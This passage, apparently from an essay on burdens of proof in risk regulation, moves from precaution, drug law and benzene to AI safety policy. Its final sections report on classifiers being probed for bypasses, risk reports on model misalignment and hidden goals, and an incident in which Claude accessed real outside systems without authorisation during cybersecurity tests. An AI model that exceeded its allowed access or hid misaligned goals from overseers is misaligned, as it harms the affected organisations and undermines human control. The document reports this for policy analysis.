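If wrongly permitting the bacterium would be 100 times as bad as wrongly restricting it (*L* = 100*C*), the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. If it would be only four times as bad (*L* = 4*C*), the threshold is 20 percent. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. By the same reasoning, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

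Only the ratio of the losses matters, as Jeffrey observed of such decisions generally. The regulator therefore has to estimate how many times worse one mistake would be than the other, but doesn't have to put a price on the world's crops. In an ordinary year, refusing the permit might only make farmers buy more fertiliser, so *L* could easily be 100*C*. During a famine, a refusal could cost lives, and *L* might be only 4*C*. A regulator with a credence of 10 percent should refuse the permit for the same bacterium in the first case and grant it in the second.

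The formula can also be used to work out what someone's limit implies. Compton's limit of three in a million makes sense if destroying the world would be about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. If we count only people alive at the time, that makes giving up the bomb as bad as losing about 7,000 lives. If Compton expected the bomb to save more lives than that, his limit was stricter than a simple count of lives would require, perhaps because he also allowed for future generations.

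The costs of error also affect which test is worth running. The greenhouse trial described earlier catches 80 percent of strains that would spread and raises false alarms for 5 percent of harmless ones. Suppose a more sensitive version, which counts faint traces as an alarm, catches 95 percent but raises false alarms for 30 percent. If the regulator starts with a 10 percent credence that a strain would spread, a clean result lowers it to 2.3 percent in the original trial and to 0.8 percent in the sensitive one. A regulator with a 1 percent threshold would refuse the permit even after a clean result from the original trial, so running it once would waste money. A regulator with a 20 percent threshold should prefer the original trial, because using the sensitive one would lead it to reject six times as many harmless strains.

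All this assumes the regulator wants to minimise expected loss. Some people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, or that it matters whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. The regulator can allow for such views by adjusting *L* or *C*, but the laboratory and the critic will probably disagree about the adjustment.

### Who must produce the evidence

A regulator with a 1 percent threshold could require the laboratory to show that the bacterium is at least 99 percent likely to be safe, or require the critic to show that the chance of danger is above 1 percent. Once all the evidence is in, both requirements lead to the same decision, even though they place the burden on opposite sides. The threshold is a standard of proof and does not determine who must run the trial, pay for it and submit the results.

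One reason to give these tasks to the laboratory is that it might otherwise prefer not to know the risks. Sachs (2011) argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that firms have a motive to study a product's risks if they cannot sell it without data. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can act, a firm may gain by not studying the risks.

Failing to produce evidence can itself be evidence. Solum imagines a son, Tom, who reads his dead mother's will and burns it. A court can infer that the will probably favoured his brother, since Tom would otherwise have had little reason to destroy it. Similarly, a regulator should consider danger more likely if a laboratory destroys its trial records the day before a hearing.

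In another of Solum's examples, a company shreds old files every two years under a routine policy, and nobody can tell what they contained. A court could presume that the files were unfavourable to the company if destroying them was unreasonable. This presumption would encourage companies to keep their records, but it would not make it more probable that this company had done something wrong.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

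The threshold formula treats granting a permit and refusing it as final decisions. But a regulator that refuses a permit this year can usually grant it next year, whereas it cannot undo a worldwide spread. This difference is a reason to wait if waiting will bring useful evidence.

Suppose *L* = 4*C* and the strain would be useful for twenty years, so that a year's delay costs *C*/20. A one-year trial would show for certain whether the strain is dangerous. If it is safe, waiting costs one year's benefit, and if it is dangerous, waiting prevents the whole loss. Waiting is better than releasing the strain now when:

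p > (C/20) / (C/20 + 4C) ≈ 0.012

So a credence of just over 1 percent justifies the delay, but a permanent refusal requires 20 percent. The original greenhouse trial sometimes gives wrong results, so the threshold for waiting on it is higher, at about 3 percent. A regulator with a credence of 10 percent would therefore grant the permit if it had to make a final decision today, but should order the trial if it can.

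A year's delay without a trial does just as much harm as a year's delay for one, but the regulator learns nothing from it. Delays can also add up, because a critic can ask for a second trial after the first, and twenty delays of a year each amount to a permanent ban that nobody decided to impose. The regulator can guard against this by saying in advance which results would lead it to grant the permit.

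The harm from delay can also be irreversible. If there is a famine and 60 percent of the strain's benefit would come in the first year, even a perfect trial is worth waiting for only if the regulator's credence that the strain is dangerous is above 13 percent. At 10 percent, the regulator should permit the release now, because a later permit could not save people who starved during the trial.

Sometimes the harm is already under way, as in an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes. A lake seems to be dying for reasons that nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the chemical will save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die regardless. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value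 of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. Adding the chemical therefore gains 7 if the first group is right and loses 5 otherwise, so it is worth doing if the probability that they are right is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. If the lake would die before anyone could find out who is right, deciding to wait is the same as deciding not to treat it.

### The Rio and Wingspread versions of the precautionary principle

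The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and asked for an open and democratic process that considers all alternatives, including doing nothing.

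Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. The damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition sets how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is the action to take. Manson used these parts to build an extreme version, which he called the catastrophe principle.

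| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without using uncertainty as a reason for delay |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
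| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | A mere possibility | Precautionary measures |

Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions still comply with the Rio version if they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. This version fits easily with the threshold formula, which never requires certainty and takes the cost of precautions into account. Other versions conflict with such calculations. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* cites one by Aven, which calls for caution without limiting it to cost-effective measures.

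The Wingspread version assigns the burden of proof but sets no standard of proof, so the burden could be light or almost impossible to meet. Sachs defends a version in which the threat must be serious and the proponent can win by showing that the risk is acceptable. A legislature could even let the proponent win by showing that the benefits outweigh the costs.

"Precautionary measures" is also vague. Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up an activity from making harm less likely, limiting it, and repairing it afterwards. For the bacterium, these could mean refusing the permit, engineering the strain to die after one season, restricting it to isolated fields, or storing enough grain and seed to recover from a crop failure. The wording also leaves open who should pay.

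### Whether a strong principle forbids every option

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, but considers them truisms needed only to answer people who demand certainty. Nearly a fifth of Americans took that position in a poll he cites, agreeing that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

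In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He allows that someone must first show that the risk is minimally plausible. He objects that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". For example, if releasing a bacterium might destroy crops but withholding it might prolong a famine, the principle forbids both. It also forbids a one-year trial, because the strain might escape and people might starve in the meantime.

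He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, they tend to assume nature is harmless, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A person who pictures the engineered microbe spreading across a continent may never think of the people who would go hungry without it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, that few defenders of the precautionary principle hold the version Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the risks of regulating and not regulating are seldom equally large. This reply answers Sunstein's objection when the alternative to the bacterium is buying fertiliser for another year, but not during a famine, when both options could be disastrous.

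Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds several other replies inadequate. Some defenders would ignore any risk below a fixed level of evidence, but the evidence for a precaution's side effects can also exceed that level, and the principle would then recommend both taking the precaution and not taking it. Per Sandin suggests considering only the danger at issue. On this view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objects that there is no good reason to disregard a plausible and significant harm.

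Steel's own solution is to require that precautions be proportional, and he defines proportionality by two rules. Under consistency, the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under efficiency, the least costly of the precautions that pass this test is preferable.

Suppose the regulator adopts the rule "forbid anything that might cause mass starvation". During a famine, this rule cannot justify refusing the permit, because the refusal might also cause mass starvation. The regulator could instead require experimental evidence of harm. Suppose a trial has shown that the strain survives in soil and kills the microbes that crops need, while the prediction that a refusal would cause mass starvation rests only on a guess about next year's rain. The new rule then counts against the release but not against the refusal. If a two-year suspension would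 protect the crops just as well as a permanent ban would, the suspension is the more efficient choice.

This answers the charge that every strong version is paralysing, but hard choices remain. If the evidence for both disasters is equally good, a rule based on evidence quality cannot favour either option, so the regulator has to compare their size and probability. The result can also depend on what counts as a disaster. A threshold of one million deaths might include both the famine and the crop failure, while a threshold of a hundred million might include only the crop failure. Steel's method starts by choosing a safety target, and the laboratory and the critic would probably disagree about that as well.

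The principle may be more useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Solum calls this condition ignorance and argues that no single strategy is always the rational one. For instance, if we treat every possibility as equally likely, the probability we assign to each depends on how we divide them up. The chance that the strain spreads is one half if the only alternative is that it dies out, but one third if we add the possibility that it survives only where farmers apply it.

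Another strategy, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. For the dying lake, the worst case is −12 without the chemical and −17 with it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. A rival rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available result. That option is adding the chemical, which has a maximum shortfall of 5 rather than 7. People have defended both rules as interpretations of the precautionary principle. Jeffrey described a close relative of maximin as extremely pessimistic, because it treats nature as an opponent, though he accepted that it might suit some decisions.

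Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases in which the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the threats are realistic, the other options could have unacceptable results, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The bacterium might meet these conditions when fertiliser is plentiful, but it would fail the last one during a famine, when the gains would include saving lives. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer.

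### The case for presuming that innovation is permitted

Many critics of strong precaution favour the opposite default, under which people may introduce a new technology unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. They argue for it partly by pointing to the harm that regulation can do. Sachs quotes Jonathan Adler's complaint that the precautionary principle "turns a blind eye" to harms that happen because a technology is missing. Sachs also quotes the libertarian writer Ronald Bailey, who imagines a "Federal Leaping Commission" that lets people leap only once they have proved that no living thing will ever be hurt as a result, which nobody could prove.

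There is also an argument from liberty. Under the traditional harm principle, a government may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others, and the harm normally has to be severe and probable. If this principle is right, the government must justify refusing the laboratory a permit, and the mere possibility of harm is not enough.

Perhaps the best argument for permitting new products by default is that most are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 is dangerous and the regulator knows nothing else about the product it is reviewing. By the threshold formula, permitting it is better unless *L* is more than 999 times *C*. For a new kind of tractor or kitchen knife, *L* is far smaller than that, because the manufacturer can recall a faulty model, courts can compensate the people it injures, and engineers can learn from the accidents. Making every manufacturer prove safety first would delay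 999 useful products to stop one dangerous one.

The same arithmetic favours caution when the possible loss is more than 999 times as large, as it may be for the world's crops. Courts would also be of little use then, because no laboratory could pay for the damage from a worldwide famine. Sachs argues that lawsuits work poorly even for smaller harms when they are spread over many people, appear decades later or have complicated causes, but concedes that strong precaution should not govern every risk.

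Adler's complaint is mainly a reason to count *C* properly, which regulators can do under either default. They may well underestimate it, because the families of people killed by an approved product know whom to blame, while people who would have eaten better with a rejected strain may never have heard of it. The laboratory, however, has a financial motive to remind the regulator of these people.

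Regulators can permit innovation by default and still require firms to gather information about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Alessandra Arcuri under which both sides share the burden. Anyone who wants to restrict an activity must offer some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm, and anyone who wants approval for it must supply certain information about it. Under such a scheme, the laboratory would have to hand over its trial results to get its permit, but it wouldn't have to prove that the strain is safe.

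### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The credence threshold for a ban falls as the possible loss, *L*, grows. If *L* is a million times *C*, a credence of about one in a million is enough. If *L* includes the lives of everyone who might ever be born, the threshold can fall below any credence that a regulator could defend. To justify a ban, a critic would then only have to say that the bacterium might end humanity. The regulator may think this absurd, but could hardly show that its probability is below one in 10²⁰.

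The laboratory could answer with a catastrophe of its own, arguing that without the bacterium, hunger could start a war that ends humanity. Manson raises a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, that a precaution might also lead to a catastrophe, and compares it to the reply to Pascal that some other god might punish believers. The regulator would then have to compare, say, a two-in-a-billion chance of extinction from releasing the strain with a three-in-a-billion chance from refusing it. The formula favours the release, but nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two numbers apart.

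Jeffrey finds a milder version of this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that we are better off if we believe in seeking knowledge. Jeffrey takes him to mean that the search is worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, a chance of about one in 1,000 of finding it is enough to justify the search. Jeffrey adds that such arguments support a course of action, not a belief. The argument for seeking knowledge is attractive partly because the search takes so little effort, whereas a regulator that acted on every warning of extinction might have to ban nearly every new technology.

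Regulators could avoid this by ignoring probabilities below some limit, but small probabilities can matter. Even Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. A fixed limit also creates a sudden jump in the number of expected deaths counted. With eight billion people alive and a limit of one in a million, a 1.1-in-a-million chance of extinction would count as 8,800 expected deaths, while a 0.9-in-a-million chance would count as none instead of 7,200. As the example of the 100,000 farms showed, a regulator can also get a risk under the limit by dividing it into small enough pieces.

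Martin Peterson once formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. If that outcome is human extinction, the rule might leave a regulator with no options, since it is hard to think of one that has exactly zero probability of leading to extinction.

A minimum probability for considering a risk makes more sense as a judgement about the quality of the estimates than as a claim that unlikely deaths matter less than likely ones. If a regulator's scientists cannot distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, the regulator learns nothing by comparing such numbers and should decide on other grounds. The minimum could be lower in fields where people can estimate small probabilities reliably.

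Another proposal is to require a credible account of how the disaster would happen. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle that applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for a catastrophe. David Resnik similarly recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. He would judge plausibility by asking, for example, whether the hypothesis is coherent, precise and simple, and whether it has precedents.

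This test excludes Pascal's mugger, who offers no mechanism that anyone could check. The critic's five steps to worldwide crop loss would pass, and so would the worry that the Brookhaven collider might produce strangelets. The laboratory's story about a war would need much more detail to pass.

But the test can be too strict. A doctor who saw one asbestos worker after another fall ill would have had good reason to worry without knowing how the fibres damaged their lungs. Turner and Hartzell argue more generally that the more evidence a precautionary principle demands, the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

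It can also be too lenient. Resnik accepts that a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. If a mechanism were enough for the formula to apply to a threat, an enormous *L* would again justify a ban.

A credible mechanism is therefore a better reason for a trial than for a ban. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify restrictions. Alan Randall would also demand less evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. Both ideas fit the low threshold for waiting. The critic's five steps could be enough to justify a one-year greenhouse trial, which would help the regulator decide whether to do anything more drastic. Trials won't help with every danger. If the critic fears a mutation so rare that it would appear only after farmers had spread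 the strain over millions of fields, a clean greenhouse trial would hardly change the regulator's credence, and the regulator would have to decide without much help from experiment.

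## How laws and AI safety rules assign the burden

A rule that assigns a burden of proof must specify who has to show what, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if nobody produces it. It also matters whether the burden falls on the party that holds the information. American drug law puts the burden on the manufacturer. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia, the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden on the regulator. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, left the burden with the country that complained.

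| | New drugs | Benzene | Pulp mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | The manufacturer must show that the drug is safe and that it works | The regulator must show that the existing exposure limit leaves a significant risk | Argentina must show that Uruguay's mill harms the river or that Uruguay was careless |
| Standard of proof | Adequate safety tests, and controlled trials from which experts could fairly conclude that the drug works | More likely than not | No stated probability, but the Court looked for conclusive evidence |
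| If nobody shows anything | The drug stays off the market | The old limit stays | The mill keeps running |
| Who holds the information | The manufacturer | Mostly employers | Mostly Uruguay and the mill's owner |

### New drugs

In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the mixture. The next year Congress passed an act that made manufacturers submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but an application took effect after 60 days if the agency did nothing. When the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had doubts about thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, she had to keep finding the application incomplete to prevent it from taking effect. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so a new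 drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

Congress also began to require evidence that drugs work. Under the provisions at issue in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* (U.S. Court of Appeals), the government can refuse a drug if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists insufficient information about safety as a separate ground for refusal. The FDA can therefore turn down an untested drug without concluding that it is dangerous, which would be an argument from ignorance.

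The "substantial evidence" standard specifies a kind of evidence rather than a probability. The statute requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, as quoted in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (D. Del. 1970). For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each trial by luck, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, but only if the agency knows about every trial, including the failures.

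The 1962 rules also applied to drugs that were already on sale. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) describes how expert panels reviewed some 16,500 claims that manufacturers had made for about 4,000 drugs and found that 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. Many of those drugs may have worked, but the companies had little reason to look for proof before the law required it. The Court also held that a manufacturer could lose its approval without a hearing if it offered no evidence that met the standard on its face. Hynson had offered enough evidence to get a hearing, but it could still lose its approval there.

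Drug manufacturers can meet a heavy burden of proof because they can test a drug in stages, on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands. If the drug is harmful, an early trial injures a small number of people who agreed to take part. Staged testing isn't possible for a harm that would reach everybody the first time it happened.

### Benzene at work

In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut its limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Workers with much heavier exposure had developed leukaemia, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit at the lowest level employers could feasibly meet. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011) notes that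 OSHA thought it impossible to estimate the danger at low levels, even roughly. A federal appeals court struck down the new limit because OSHA hadn't specified the risk it would reduce.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), though no single opinion, including Justice John Paul Stevens's leading one, had a majority. According to the Court's syllabus, OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level of benzene existed. The agency had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk of harm to health, and it had not even tried.

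This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because OSHA must show that the risk is more likely than not significant, not that a worker will more likely than not fall ill. Stevens thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. He also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and to act without waiting for deaths.

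But the standard can give odd results when the science is uncertain. Suppose one agency has a 60 percent credence that a chemical kills one exposed worker in 1,000, and a 40 percent credence that it kills nobody. A second agency has a 40 percent credence that another chemical kills one exposed worker in 100, and a 60 percent credence that it is harmless. Only the first agency can regulate, although its workers face a 0.06 percent chance of death and the second agency's workers face a 0.4 percent chance. For a catastrophe that is very bad but probably won't happen, a rule of this kind would nearly always favour doing nothing, unless the regulator could treat a small chance of it as a significant risk, which Stevens's wording perhaps allows.

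According to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had failed to meet its burden, but would also have required it to show that the costs were reasonably related to the benefits. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

OSHA then made the estimate it had called impossible, calculating that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. In 1987 it brought back the limit of 1 part per million. The ruling had forced the agency to do better science, but it had also left the old limit in place for most of a decade. In 1989 the epidemiologists William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths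 among workers. The burden of proof had fallen on OSHA, which could inspect workplaces but did not run them, and employers had no particular reason to help.

Benzene was in use throughout American industry before anyone proposed the stricter limit, whereas a new drug has no customers yet. A mistaken restriction does more harm when a product is already in use, which may make it seem natural to put the burden on the regulator for benzene and on the manufacturer for a new drug. But established use doesn't show whether a chemical is safe, and the 70 percent figure for old drugs suggests that regulators shouldn't assume somebody has checked.

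### A pulp mill on a shared river

In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the bank of the river that separates it from Argentina. It did so over Argentina's strenuous objections, and the mill began producing pulp in November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). By then Argentina had sued under a 1975 treaty between the two countries.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that its treaty with Uruguay took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that its pulp mill would not do significant damage. Uruguay replied that a treaty would have to reverse the burden of proof explicitly. The Court sided with Uruguay. It accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but not that it shifted the burden away from the country alleging a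 fact. The Court was interpreting one treaty, and other countries can still write a reversed burden into theirs.

The burden mattered because the evidence was disputed. For example, Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, but the Court was not persuaded. It found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to take due care. It also found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the two countries' joint river commission before authorising the mill, but held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy.

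Payne stresses that the Court still recognised a duty under international law to assess the environmental impact of a project that might seriously affect a neighbouring country. A country that wants to build therefore has to investigate the danger first, even though it doesn't have to prove safety in court. The Court also expected Uruguay to cooperate by providing evidence it held. This resembles the division between producing evidence and persuading a judge, and it partly makes up for placing the burden of proof on the party that knew less.

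*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* expresses regret that the Court declined to dwell on the precautionary principle, though both countries had invoked it. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, made the more practical complaint that the Court should have appointed its own experts instead of choosing between scientists the parties had hired. They were probably right that this mattered more. A court that can't assess the science has to rely heavily on the burden of proof, and better advice would have left fewer doubtful points to settle that way.

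By the time of the judgment, the mill had been running for more than two years, so the Court had measurements of its effects on the water. If the mill had been polluting the river, Uruguay could have shut it down. Putting the burden of proof on the complainant is easier to defend when evidence will arrive before the damage becomes irreversible.

### An AI model that might help to make weapons

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The companies had already written most of those frameworks on their own.

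In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of adding stricter safeguards when a model crossed certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed this threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model was clearly better than its predecessor at some relevant tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. It added that it might remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

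Like drug law, this rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is not dangerous. It requires that the danger be ruled out but doesn't state a probability. The default differs from drug law's, because a model that fails the test goes on sale with extra protection instead of staying off the market. The party with the burden also holds the information and judges whether it has met that burden, with no outside reviewer like the FDA to send the application back.

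The decision makes sense because the safeguards impose a small burden. They included classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. These sometimes block legitimate questions and use a moderate amount of extra computing power. If lacking the safeguards when they were needed would be 1,000 times as bad as having them when they were not, the earlier threshold formula would justify them at any credence above about 0.1 percent, and "we can't rule it out" fairly describes a credence that low. It would be a poor reason to abandon the model altogether, because the company would lose far more and hardly any powerful new model could meet that standard.

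Anthropic also had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and here it bore the burden of supporting a positive claim. It offered rewards to people who could get round the classifiers, fixed the few weaknesses they found, and said it believed the protection was robust. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on a later company document, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. The original argument for the safeguards could have been sound and still have missed this kind of failure. Ord and his colleagues warned of the same problem in collider reviews.

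By February 2026, the company was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This delay makes it very hard to settle the matter by experiment. A greenhouse trial of the engineered bacterium would remain informative for as long as the laboratory sold that strain, whereas a year-long trial of an AI model may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses. A reassuring result would soon be out of date, although an alarming one would still be useful because the newer model is probably at least as capable.

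In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised a risk report every three to six months. Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group, objected that it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company had also argued that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one developer to achieve alone. In that case, keeping the commitment could have meant stopping permanently while competitors carried on.

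That is a reasonable argument about what one company should do, but it also shows how weak a self-imposed burden is. Alfred Sidgwick thought a burden could bind people only if someone had the authority to impose it. A company that writes its own rule can release itself when following the rule becomes expensive.

### Thinking the risk is low without finding it shown

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models up to July. Much of the 186-page report concerns misalignment, which means that an AI system has goals or habits its developers did not intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from milder kinds. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous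 rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

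The reviewers could consistently say both because their own opinion rested mainly on their view that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Similarly, a doctor can believe that a patient's lump is harmless because most such lumps are, even if the scan is too blurred to show it. In Aijaz and colleagues' terms, the reviewers had enough evidence for their own belief, but Anthropic had not met its dialectical burden.

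If the reviewers are right about the company's methods, its "low" rating is weak evidence, like a clean result from the greenhouse trial that missed most of the dangerous strains. But the reviewers' own belief rests on the argument that the system is too weak to do much harm. That argument has to be made again for every stronger system, and at some point it will be false. A company that relied on it would eventually need a convincing argument about the model's goals or the safeguards, which are the parts the reviewers found inadequate.

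The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it asked for no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Some examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Readers of the public version were therefore less able to judge the monitoring than readers of the internal one, and were probably more reassured.

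In a February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In November, after seeing a great deal of private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to trigger precautions before the risk is high, so low risk does not prove that the models were below it.

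In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Unlike the laboratory that kept its strain's design secret for purely commercial reasons, Anthropic may also have had a safety reason, since helping competitors move faster could increase the danger. But the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

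Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists can draw their own conclusions. Her proposal would make the burden of proof easier to meet, whichever side the law assigned it to.

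An outside demand for evidence can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed, as happened at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR then found a fourth incident in transcripts the scan had missed. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which was much stronger evidence than the first scan could give that no other such incidents had occurred.

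### Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

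This would put a heavier burden on developers than drug law puts on manufacturers. The FDA requires trials from which experts *could* fairly conclude that a drug works. A consensus means that most experts have actually reached the conclusion, which can take years even when the evidence is good, as it did with ulcers. The signatories could answer that a delay of a few years is worth accepting if the alternative might be extinction, and the threshold formula supports this if their fears deserve even modest credence.

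How developers would meet the burden is less clear. They can't start with a small trial on volunteers, as drug companies do. They could study weaker systems, but a sceptic can always say that the next system will behave differently, and the developers would need a way to tell how close to superintelligence they could go. Stuart Russell, another signatory, denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a request for adequate safety measures. That description is accurate only if someone can specify in advance what evidence would end the prohibition. The statement was only a few lines long and didn't attempt this.

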